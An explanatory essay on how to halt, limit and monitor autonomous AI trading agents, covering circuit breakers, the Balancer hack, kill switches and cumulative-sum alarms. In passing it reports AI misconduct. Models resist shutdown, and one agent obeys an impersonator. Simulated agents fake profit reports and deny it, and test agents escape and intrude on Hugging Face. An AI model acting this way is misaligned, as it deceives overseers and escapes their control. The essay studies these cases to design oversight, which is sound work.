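### A circuit breaker that restores human approval

Zhang allowed the agent to change its rules without approval only if a circuit breaker was in place. If the account's drawdown passes a set percentage, new rule changes need approval again until a person resets the breaker. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also recommends that a system be able to reduce an agent's autonomy without permission, but that only a person be able to increase it.

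The breaker doesn't halt trading, so it avoids some of the harm that drawdown limits did in August 2007. But the rules that caused the loss stay in force until someone removes them. The breaker suits an agent whose judgement is gradually getting worse, but would be almost useless against a fault like Knight's, which needed an immediate halt.

It never tripped during the five weeks, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Zhang could test it on a copy of the system by feeding in a false loss.

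The breaker's main weakness is that it responds only to losses. An account might start at $100,000, with 20% in one share and a breaker set at 10%. Over several weeks, rising prices bring the account to $120,000, and the agent's changes gradually let that holding grow to half of it. The breaker now won't trip until the account falls below $108,000. If the share then drops 25% overnight, the breaker trips only after the account has lost $15,000. At the original 20%, the loss would have been $6,000.

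AllPath's caps on order size and daily trades would slow such a drift but might not prevent it. The Nvidia proposal that Zhang vetoed would have raised the limits on a position after a price rise, and it passed every code check. A week later, the same proposal could have taken effect within about two minutes. An alarm on unexplained profit would not go off either, because the larger holding and the rising price would fully explain the gain.

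Hygentra's best-performing agent was limited to five open positions at a time, but in one run it stayed above that limit for 28 days and reached seven. It went on to earn more per trade than any of the other agents, so a breaker based on losses would probably not have tripped.

Other designs monitor the agent's behaviour instead of its results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers that respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. They would first slow particular agents and, if necessary, pause all but essential activity. The hospital system designed by Wu and colleagues, which has not yet been used in live care, would reduce an agent's autonomy after near-misses, delays or unusual patterns of agreement. It detects slow changes with a cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from normal until the total is large enough to matter.

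For the account above, a supervisor could track the largest holding as a percentage of the account, *x*. If 20% is normal and two points of variation are acceptable, the daily calculation is

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − 22)

with an alarm when *S* passes 15. If the holding grows from 22% to 24%, 26%, 28% and 30% on successive days, *S* goes from 0 to 2, 6, 12 and 20, and the alarm goes off on the fifth day, even if the account is at a record high. If the holding jumps to 30% for one day and then returns to 20%, *S* reaches 8 and shrinks back to zero without an alarm.

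Wu and colleagues would recalculate the baseline for what counts as normal whenever the rules or the model change. That makes sense for a hospital system whose rules seldom change, but AllPath's agent made 56 changes in five weeks. If each change reset the baseline, the holding could grow by a point at a time and never look unusual. Only the supervisor should be able to change the baseline for an agent that rewrites its own rules.

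## Who can stop an agent when control is divided

Zhang could decide alone whether AllPath kept trading, but for many agents, no single person has that power. In November 2025, thieves attacked Balancer, a system for exchanging cryptocurrencies. Several groups tried to intervene, but each could stop only part of the theft.

### The pools Balancer could pause

Balancer is a set of programs on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain. People deposit cryptocurrencies into pools. Each pool is an agent that quotes prices by a formula and trades with anyone who accepts them. Holders of Balancer's token vote on how to run the system, an arrangement called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Balancer can pause a pool, but only for a limited period after its launch.

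The attack on 3 November hit a type of pool that existed in two versions, v5 and v6. Balancer could still pause the v6 pools, but the pause period for the older v5 pools had expired.

The Balancer hack was detected at 7:46 a.m. UTC, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, which summarises Balancer's post-mortem. Within 20 minutes of the first alert, emergency controls from the security firm Hypernative had triggered on every affected network, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. A minute later, Balancer had frozen every v6 pool it could. This protected $19.3 million, and large depositors such as Crypto.com then withdrew their money safely.

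Most of the damage was in the v5 pools. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) notes that because nobody could pause them, the loss was worse and copycat thefts were possible. Other people used whatever powers they had.

| Who acted | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens | Took tokens back from the thieves about 90 minutes after the attack began | About $20 million recovered |
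| The operators of Berachain, one of the blockchains | Halted the entire chain after about two hours | About $12 million held, which a friendly hacker had intercepted and promised to return |
| Sonic, another blockchain | Froze stolen funds | The thief got around the block and moved $3.3 million |
| Independent "white-hat" hackers | Took money before the thieves could, then returned it | $3.9 million rescued |
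| Balancer and the security firm Certora | Emptied v5 pools that nobody had attacked yet | $4.1 million rescued |

The Berachain and Sonic figures are from CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*. The last two rows are from a repayment plan by Xeonus and 0xDanko, *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*. The plan's cut-off points for repaying depositors suggest that Balancer and Certora emptied the remaining pools about nine days after the theft. Those pools stayed exposed until then because nobody could pause them.

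AMBCrypto reports that Balancer "protected or recovered" $45.7 million of $121.1 million, or 38%, and that the attackers kept $75.4 million. But the $45.7 million seems to include $19.3 million in paused pools that was never stolen. If so, about $26 million came back, or 22% to 26% of the stolen money, depending on whether the $121.1 million also counts the paused pools.

### Who should hold a pause key

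A pause key is the power to freeze a pool. The v6 pools are a good argument for having one, because the freeze took about 21 minutes and did not depend on a friendly hacker reaching the pools first. Without a key, Balancer can do little more than ask depositors to leave. After finding an earlier flaw in more than 100 pools, it made about 80% of them safe and urged depositors in the rest to withdraw, according to Blockworks' *‘Critical vulnerability’ reported in Balancer v2 pools*.

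But whoever holds the key has power over other people's money. The holder, or anyone who stole the key, could freeze a pool by mistake, for profit or under pressure from a government. Many people use systems like Balancer to avoid trusting an intermediary. An expiry date is a compromise that protects depositors while the code is new. The power then lapses on the assumption that code which has survived for years is safe, but the v5 pools' code turned out not to be.

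Depositors raised a similar objection to the repayment plan. Xeonus and 0xDanko proposed that depositors claim their money within 180 days and release Balancer from liability, with a later vote on anything left over. One user replied that the DAO should never take ownership of anyone's assets, even if the owner had been offline for 180 days, and asked it to send the money straight back. A defender of the plan expected that many owners of such old deposits would never claim them, and thought sharing out what was left could compensate more victims.

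A key that stops trading but leaves withdrawals open would answer much of the objection, because its holder could not trap anyone's money. Requiring several people to approve a stop also limits abuse, though it can take time. StakeWise needed several approvals and still acted within 90 minutes, but by then it could recover only 73.5% of one of its two stolen tokens. Halting a whole blockchain, as Berachain did, is the broadest of these powers because it also stops users unconnected to the theft.

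### What each party to a retail account can stop

Several parties also share control of a private customer's trading agent. In the services that ThinkMarkets, Robinhood and other brokers launched in 2026, the customer gives the instructions, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model, the broker holds the account, and an exchange may carry out the trades.

Suppose an agent holds 100 shares priced at $60. It has an open order to buy 50 more at $58 and a stop-loss order, stored at the broker, to sell 100 if the price falls to $54. The program that runs the agent will start it again at 2 a.m. to read the overnight news.

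| Who acts | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The customer tells the agent to stop | Its current task, if it complies | Both orders and the 2 a.m. run |
| The customer disconnects it at the broker | Its access to that account | Both orders, and any trading through other accounts |
| The model provider cuts off access | New decisions by that model | Both orders, and any fixed rules or backup model in the program |
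| The broker blocks the account and cancels its orders | All trading in that account | Trading elsewhere, while the 100 shares have no stop-loss |
| The exchange halts the share | Everyone's trading in that share on the exchange | The agent's trading in everything else |

A customer who only disconnects the agent could end up with more shares. If the price falls to $58, the open order buys 50 more. If it then falls to $54, the stop-loss sells 100 of the 150 shares and leaves 50 unprotected. At $45, those 50 would have lost $650. It would be better to cancel the buy order first, leave the stop-loss in place, disconnect the agent and then delete the 2 a.m. run.

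Telling the agent to stop is the least reliable method. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. The model only produces text requesting a trade. The program holds the credentials and places the order, so revoking the credentials stops the program from trading, whatever the model writes.

Perez also collects experiments on how models respond to being stopped. In one, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message. In another, an agent obeyed a stranger who had copied the owner's display name, shutting itself down and handing over its administrator's rights. Resistance was much rarer in realistic, harmless tasks than in tests designed to provoke it. But a customer still needs a control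 that works whether the agent resists or obeys too readily, and that checks who is using it.

A model provider can stop an agent without meaning to. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not restore the public model worldwide until 1 July. If a trading agent had relied on that model without a backup, its positions would have been unattended for up to 19 days.

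The exchange knows which broker sent an order but usually not which customer's agent was behind it. US brokers also send many retail orders to trading firms rather than exchanges, as TD Ameritrade did with Knight.

That leaves the broker as the best place for a kill switch, because it controls the credentials, the orders and the shares. But the broker knows little about what the customer wanted, and Robinhood considers customers solely responsible for their agents. An agent may also act too fast for either the customer or the broker to stop it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent liquidates a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Only a limit that the customer or broker had set beforehand, such as a cap on the value of each day's sales, would help then.

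### What FINMA has asked for

Regulators have mostly dealt with divided control by placing duties on the firms they supervise. US brokers must check orders from customers' agents as they would any other orders, and ESMA expects a firm that rents an agent to be able to suspend it without the supplier's help.

The Swiss regulator FINMA warned in its Guidance 08/2024 that responsibility is hard to assign when AI systems act autonomously, their actions are hard to explain, and duties for the systems are scattered across an institution. The law firm Goldblum reports in *Regulatory update AI* that the guidance was still non-binding in July 2026 but influenced how FINMA's supervisors judged a firm's readiness. Goldblum adds that FINMA found AI governance at an early stage in many Swiss institutions.

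FINMA discussed the subject again in its annual risk report on 2 December 2026. EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026) reports that the regulator wants firms to strengthen their governance, control what AI systems can access and monitor what they do. Its concerns include poor decisions, exposed data and AI that misses money laundering. The report lists outsourcing among its eight main risks, but not autonomous AI, according to Sina's *瑞士金融监管局警示自主人工智能给金融业带来新风险* (2026).

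Access control is the most useful of these requests when an agent must be stopped, because a firm that grants access can also revoke it. But FINMA supervises institutions, so a private customer who builds an agent has no such duty.

### Stopping a team of agents

A coordinating agent divides control further when it assigns work to sub-agents. One might read the news, another buy shares and a third sell futures to hedge them. If a supervisor halts only the coordinator, the sub-agents may keep following their last instructions.

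The coordinator could pass on the stop command, and each sub-agent could pass it to any agents it has started. But this depends on every agent in the chain working properly, and the coordinator, which has to send the first message, may be the one that has gone wrong. Even if each handover succeeds 99% of the time, the command reaches only about 97% of the agents three levels down (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). With 1,000 agents at that level, about 30 would keep trading.

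It is safer to stop the sub-agents where they get their permission to trade. If each sub-agent's credential derives from the coordinator's, and the broker rejects all of them as soon as someone revokes the original, no agent has to receive a message or cooperate. The broker needs a record of which agent started which. The Dutch regulator has proposed that new agents inherit the regulatory status of the agent that created them, which would require a similar record.

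Stopping every agent at once can still leave a hedge half finished if the second agent has bought shares and the third has not yet sold the futures. Perez compares such systems to chemical plants, which operators must shut down in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the accident they want to prevent. A halted AI system also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to deal with each of them.

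For this team, the supervisor could block the buying agent and cancel its open orders and scheduled tasks. The hedging agent could then finish the hedge before the supervisor revokes the original credential. If the hedging agent is faulty, a person has to place the hedge.

All of this assumes that one organisation controls the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes that case from two others. In the second, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can stop the whole system alone. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no central authority. If a firm's agent hires another company's agent, the firm can stop paying for the hired agent and block its access, but only the other company can shut it down.

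### Permissions that expire unless renewed

At Balancer, the power to stop the v5 pools expired while the pools kept trading. It is safer to make a trading agent's permission to trade expire instead, so that the agent halts unless someone renews that permission. The supervisor then doesn't have to reach the agent to stop it, or even know that it has gone wrong.

The length of the permission limits the damage. If an agent may buy at most $500 of shares a minute and its permission lasts 15 minutes, it can buy no more than $7,500 after its last renewal. With a one-minute permission, it can buy only $500.

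Shorter permissions cause more needless halts, because they are renewed more often and renewals sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails. A 15-minute permission needs 26 renewals in a US trading day, or 6,500 in a 250-day year, which means a needless halt about every 18 months. A one-minute permission needs 97,500 renewals a year, which means about ten needless halts a year.

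The agent must not be able to renew its own permission, or the expiry date offers no protection. A person who has to click a button every 15 minutes will soon click it without looking. A firm could instead ask a person to renew the permission each morning and have a separate program renew it during the day, as long as the agent's positions match the broker's records. Daily renewal may be too much to ask of a retail customer, but weekly renewal would at least stop an agent whose owner had forgotten about it or fallen ill.

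The expiry of the agent's permission should block only trades that add risk, as a well-designed kill switch does. Open orders also need an expiry time, because an order already at the exchange can still fill after the agent's permission expires.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that lawmakers put too much faith in the kill switch as a device. A switch is only a piece of technology, while stopping is an institutional practice that depends on four things:

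- what people can interrupt, how quickly and with what side effects;
- who may interrupt it, and against whose objection;
- what evidence is enough to justify doing so;
- whose knowledge counts when people make or challenge the decision.

An escalator is a simple case. Anyone may press the red stop button, the accident is visible, and no expertise is needed. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in the steps for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. Trained professionals also hold back. Perez cites a study that found pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to try again.

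With an AI agent, each answer has to come from a different party. The customer in the earlier example knows what the agent was supposed to do, the model provider may have a record of its reasoning, and the broker sees the orders. No one is responsible for combining this information, and the first party to notice a problem may not be able to identify the agent. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

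An agent can also falsify the records used to supervise it. In one experiment that Perez describes, simulated financial agents threatened with dismissal faked their profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when asked. A supervisor who relied on those reports would have seen no reason to stop the agents. Barings had the same weakness when it let Leeson answer questions about his own account.

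### What stopped the AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language-model systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed in advance, each without access to the other's answers. He resolved disagreements by a set procedure and judged the difficult cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

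In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system while the harm was happening. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

A built-in kill switch was the least common way to stop a system. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classifies 506 as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology.

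The pattern reverses for agents, meaning systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Among these, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. But only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so the database contains very little evidence about anything like a trading agent.

The 80% also depends on what counts as a stop. Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. When a security robot ran into a child in a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez still counts the incident as having no stop. Many harms are over in seconds, so the figure is high partly because of this rule. The database also misses most cases in which someone stopped a system before it caused harm and nobody reported it.

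The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most incidents had no stop and two careless coders would also agree often. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that the models would agree about 63% of the time by chance. They agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, with a kappa of 0.32. Both could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

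The split between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest result. Perez has no measure of agreement for it, and under his rules deepfakes and similar content on platforms count as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. The finding that most recorded harms were not stopped partway is better supported, because it also holds for the incidents on which both models agreed independently.

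### Seven binding duties in forty sets of rules

Perez also surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make stopping possible: the EU's AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one in Vietnam. Just three of the seven cover stopping a system in operation, while the others mostly cover suspending a service or its use. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart.

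This count understates how well rules cover financial firms, because Perez leaves out rules for existing activities that now use AI. That would exclude RTS 6 and the US market access rule. The larger gap is in retail trading, where the broker has duties but the customer who supervises the agent has almost none.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, and backup measures for when a stop fails. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. Public authorities would have emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on, such as cloud services.

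The emergency power raises the same objection as Balancer's pause key, as the June order to Anthropic shows. The government said that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Users around the world lost access while the two sides disagreed. If a similar order covered trading agents, the government would also have to specify who may close their open positions.

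## Watch, limit or halt: a worked decision

A supervisor with full power to stop an agent still has to decide whether to do so, often before anyone knows why the agent is behaving oddly. The case below and all its figures are invented to show what that decision depends on.

An investment firm's agent trades the shares of large companies, and its designers forecast that it would make $5,000 an hour. For the past week it has made $20,000 an hour, or about $650,000 in all. Most of the profit came from buying shares in small suppliers just after the shares of their big customers rose, which nobody designed it to do. Profit attribution shows that the trades and prices are real.

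The suppliers' share prices may really lag behind their customers', in which case the agent has found a good strategy. Or the agent's own buying may be pushing up the prices of thinly traded shares, and the gains will vanish when it sells. The supervisor estimates that in the second case each further hour of buying would add $1 million to the eventual loss. An analyst needs three hours to find out which explanation is right, and the supervisor must choose what the agent does in the meantime.

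### How likely must harm be to justify a halt?

Five quantities matter:

- *q*, the chance that the cause is harmful
- *h*, the harm per hour if it is ($1 million)
- *g*, the gain per hour if it is not ($20,000)
- *T*, the hours the inquiry takes (3)
- *C*, the cost of stopping and restarting ($100,000), which covers managing the agent's hedges by hand and retesting it

If the agent keeps trading, the firm's expected result is

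(1 − *q*) × *gT* − *q* × *hT*

If the supervisor halts it, the firm loses *C* for certain. The firm keeps the shares it already owns either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Halting is better when −*C* is greater than the expected result of carrying on, which rearranges to

*q* > (*gT* + *C*) / ((*h* + *g*)*T*)

Here the threshold is $160,000 / $3.06 million, or about 5%. If the analyst needed only one hour, the threshold would be $120,000 / $1.02 million, or about 12%. A shorter inquiry raises the threshold because the firm pays the same $100,000 for less protection. If the inquiry took under six minutes, halting would always cost more than it saved, since the agent could not lose $100,000 in that time.

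The record of past alarms is a reasonable starting point for *q*. At the imaginary bank with 400 agents, about one alarm in twelve (8%) was real. A supervisor with that record should halt the agent if the inquiry will take three hours, but let it run if the inquiry will take one.

The threshold depends heavily on *h*, which is also the hardest figure to estimate.

| Harm per hour if the cause is harmful | Halt during a three-hour inquiry if *q* is above |
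|---|---|
| $100,000 | 44% |
| $1 million | 5% |
| $10 million | 0.5% |

The profit matters much less. Doubling *g* to $40,000 an hour would raise the threshold only from 5% to 7%, so an agent's unusual success is a weak argument for leaving it alone. Knight lost money at an average rate of over $600 million an hour, and at that rate almost any real suspicion would have justified a halt.

### Why a position cap can beat both extremes

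The supervisor could also let the agent continue at a tenth of its usual size. Suppose this cuts both the gain and the harm by 90%, and that the firm avoids the $100,000 cost because the agent still manages its own hedges. The table gives the expected result over three hours.

| Chance of harm | Keep trading | Cap at a tenth | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$29,400 | +$2,940 | −$100,000 |
| 5% | −$93,000 | −$9,300 | −$100,000 |
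| 10% | −$246,000 | −$24,600 | −$100,000 |
| 50% | −$1,470,000 | −$147,000 | −$100,000 |

The cap is the best choice whenever *q* is between about 2% and 35%. The width of this range is useful because few supervisors could say whether the chance of harm is 4% or 8%, but many could say that it is somewhere between 2% and 35%.

In this example the cap is the best choice because it avoids the fixed cost of a halt. A cap can also be best when halting costs nothing, if harm grows faster than the agent's trading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyses the similar question of how many of an agent's actions a person should review. If every unreviewed action does the same expected harm, the cheapest policy is to review all actions or none, but if errors spread into later actions, reviewing only some can be cheapest. In that case, the best policy is to review about a fifth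 of actions when expected harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and almost all of them when it is 80% of that cost.

Position size can work the same way. If the invented agent buys twice as many shares, it pushes the price up twice as far and holds twice as many shares at the inflated price, so the harm is roughly four times as large. If *s* is the agent's size as a fraction of normal, the expected result per hour is

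(1 − *q*) × *gs* − *q* × *hs*²

which is highest when *s* = (1 − *q*)*g* / (2*qh*). With *q* at 5%, that is 0.19. At about a fifth of its normal size, the agent would make an expected $1,800 an hour, whereas at full size it would lose $31,000.

A cap does little about misconduct, since an agent that spoofs the market with small orders is still spoofing.

### Growing harm, live evidence and other people's losses

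The threshold formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. Suppose instead that the rate starts at zero and rises steadily to $2 million an hour by the end of the third hour. The total over three hours is still $3 million, so the threshold for a three-hour inquiry stays at 5%. But for a one-hour inquiry it rises to 34%, and for a six-hour inquiry it falls to under 2%. With *q* at 5%, the expected gain from letting the agent run exceeds the expected harm for the first 34 minutes. The supervisor can use that time for quick checks, then halt the agent if they don't settle the question.

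The formula also assumes that the analyst can find the answer while the agent is stopped. Old records may not show whether the suppliers' prices would hold up if the firm sold, but the firm could test this by selling a small part of the holding and watching the price. To learn how the agent reacts to the market, though, someone may have to let it trade. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) considers supervisors whose agents know things that the supervisors cannot observe. It separates the immediate value of correcting an action from the value of what people learn. A halt can provide the correction but reduce the learning. In the invented case, running the agent for an hour at a tenth of its size costs an expected $3,100, which is worth paying if the hour settles whether the firm has a strategy worth $20,000 an hour.

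The third assumption is that the firm bears all the harm. If the agent's buying also costs other investors $4 million an hour, the total harm is $5 million an hour and the threshold falls to about 1%. A firm that counted only its own losses would keep trading at a 3% chance of harm, even though the combined losses would justify a halt.

A firm may profit from an agent's collusion or spoofing even though the conduct is harmful. Its only financial reasons to stop the agent are then possible fines and damage to its reputation. The firm should therefore treat such conduct as forbidden and not weigh it against the profit.

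Halting can also hurt other people. If stopping the agent would cost clients $200,000 in lost quotes, adding that to *C* raises the threshold from 5% to 12%. The calculation leaves out what other firms do, and in May 2010 the harm came from many firms pausing at the same time.

### What is it worth to judge before acting?

A supervisor who knew the cause would allow the good trades and stop the bad ones. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out the value of that knowledge while studying whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

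In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. *U* is the value of the action to the person, and switching off is worth zero. Without the person's judgement, the best the robot can do is act if the average value of *U*, written E[*U*], is positive. That is worth max(E[*U*], 0), the larger of the average and zero. If a person who knows *U* decides, no harmful action goes ahead, which is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The value of waiting for the person is therefore

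E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative. Suppose an expert on small suppliers' shares can judge the invented agent's trades within minutes, and ignore the $100,000 cost of a halt for simplicity. Over three hours, *U* is +$60,000 with a 95% chance and −$3 million with a 5% chance. The average is −$93,000, so a supervisor without the expert would halt the agent and earn nothing. The expert would let it run only in the 95% of cases where the trades are sound, earning $57,000 on average. The expert's judgement is therefore worth $57,000.

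If the chance of harm were only 1%, the average result would be +$29,400 without an expert and +$59,400 with one, a difference of $30,000. The expert's judgement is worth little when the outcome is already nearly certain, because there is little left to learn.

Mistakes reduce this value quickly. If the expert is wrong one time in ten in either direction, the firm misses some good trades and lets through some very bad ones:

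0.95 × 0.9 × $60,000 − 0.05 × 0.1 × $3 million = $36,300

The value reaches zero at an error rate of about 28%. Above that rate, the firm would do better to halt the agent without asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also uses a fixed probability that the person acts rationally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. That is optimistic for a trading floor, given that the Citigroup trader confirmed an order worth about $196 billion. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and solves the game for any pattern of human error.

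A supervisor can also fail to act. In the incidents that Perez classified, someone stopped the system in 32% of those involving agents and 18% of those involving tools that were not agents.

Requiring approval also delays trades. AllPath's supervisor took up to two hours to approve trades in volatile shares, by which time a good trade may have disappeared. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions, in which an agent learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low. Asking less often should also reduce warning fatigue.

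The original paper's main result is that a robot that serves a person but is unsure what the person values has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because the person's decision to press it is evidence that the action was bad. This reason weakens if the person often errs or the robot is overconfident, and it can disappear if the robot can learn the same thing elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) examines agents that treat their goal as settled, for which human intervention is only an obstacle. An agent trained purely to maximise profit is closer to this kind, which is one more reason for a kill switch that works without its cooperation.

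### Catching a slow change with a cumulative sum

All these calculations start with someone noticing a change. The hypothetical supervisor noticed a week of fourfold profits, but the agent may have started gradually buying suppliers' shares before that. The cumulative sum, the method used earlier to track an account's largest holding, can detect such a shift sooner. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954.

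Each day, the firm measures how far a figure is above its normal level. It divides this by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies, to get *z*. The earlier formula then becomes

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *z* − *k*)

with an alarm when *S* passes a limit *L*. Here *k* is the amount of daily variation that the firm tolerates. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, recommends setting *k* at half the size of the shift that the firm wants to catch. For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5.

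Suppose suppliers' shares normally make up 10% of the agent's purchases, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The change begins on day 5, and *L* is 3.5.

| Day | Suppliers' share of purchases | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
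| 8 | 15% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 18% | 1.6 | 3.9 (alarm) |

On day 7, for example, *S* is 0.8 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.3. No single day is more than two standard deviations above normal, so an alarm set at three would not have gone off.

Raising *L* reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table gives averages for *k* = 0.5 and a lasting shift of one standard deviation. The limits and false-alarm intervals are from Bourazas's slides, which also give the approximation used to calculate the delays.

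| Limit *L* | Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 days | 5 days |
| 3.5 | 200 days | 7 days |
| 5.1 | 1,000 days | 10 days |

Moving from the second row to the third makes false alarms five times rarer and adds about three days of delay. At the bank with 400 agents, that would cut false alarms from about 500 a year to 100. The trade is favourable because the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) reports a similar bound on the delay for an alarm that monitors groups of agents. Whether three extra days are acceptable depends on *h*. They would be far too many for a loss of $1 million an hour, but probably fine for a drift that costs $5,000 a day.

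An alarm that checks each day separately and triggers at three standard deviations would take 44 days on average to detect the same shift. With the same rate of false alarms, a cumulative sum would take about ten. The advantage is smaller when the change builds up gradually. *GeomHerd* (2026), a study of herding in simulated markets, includes a simple test of this kind, with median delays of 28 steps for a cumulative sum and 49 for a rule that checked one observation at a time. Firms often run both because the single-day rule reacts immediately to a large jump.

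These averages hold only if each day's figure is independent of the last. Trading data often breaks this condition, because an agent that splits a large purchase over several days will have several high days in a row. In an example from Bourazas, moderate correlation between consecutive observations cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 days to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's figure from the previous ones and monitor only the prediction errors.

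The agent's trading speed also matters. A cumulative sum counts observations, so it needs the same number of them whether they arrive over a minute or a month. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that many monitors in use instead discount old data at a fixed rate in clock time. Such a monitor, if tuned for an agent that trades once an hour, may work badly when the agent starts trading every second.

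A firm also has to choose a figure that changes quickly when something goes wrong. Profit is a poor choice because luck affects it so much. Yashchin and his co-authors applied the method to fund managers and found that it could detect within 40 months that a manager was doing no better than the market benchmark, compared with the 40 years that people often say it takes to judge a manager. Even 40 months is much too slow for a trading agent. What the agent buys, how much it holds and how often it cancels orders are likely to give clearer signals within days.

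### How can anyone write a rule for behaviour nobody foresaw?

The supervisor in the example could track purchases of suppliers' shares only after thinking of them. An agent's next unexpected action may be different, and a monitor that looks for listed kinds of misconduct would miss it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a general problem. Nobody can write an objective that rewards the right behaviour in every situation, just as no employment contract covers everything that might happen at work.

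*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine in its office in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and told people it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version with improved models did much better in the office. But when the system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

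A list of products that the agent was allowed to buy would have blocked the order for live fish, which no sensible designer would have thought to ban by name. A minimum price would have stopped the agent from selling the cubes below cost or giving away the PlayStation.

A firm can do the same with a trading agent by describing what it may do and rejecting everything else. The invented agent might be allowed to trade only shares in the 300 largest companies, with no more than 2% of a share's daily volume and a total position of at most $20 million. A hard block would then reject its first order for a small supplier's shares. The agent could ask for an exception, and someone would judge the idea before the firm owned any of those shares. That decision is much easier than the one the supervisor faced after a week of buying.

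This approach blocks good surprises along with bad ones. If the suppliers' prices do lag, the firm loses some profit every day the agent waits for approval. A firm could reduce that loss by allowing small trades outside the list, for example up to $50,000 in total, so that the agent can test an idea without risking large losses.

Permitted actions can also add up to forbidden conduct such as spoofing or collusion, so firms still need to monitor for suspicious patterns. For losses, though, the reply answers most of the objection, because a limit on the total position keeps *h* down however the agent builds that position.

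Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act is based on the assumptions that regulators can define a system's boundaries when a company deploys it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Both assumptions are less reliable for an agent that adapts. The firm should keep the list of permissions where the agent cannot edit it, and review the list whenever the agent's job or model changes.

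### Barclays' attempt to read an agent's internal signals

Better evidence about what an agent is doing can help more than a better alarm rule. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested how soon a monitor could tell that a language model had started making things up. At the same rate of false alarms, a better way of scoring each token (a word or part of one) shortened the delay by about 13 tokens. Combining the scores in a cumulative sum shortened it by another four or five.

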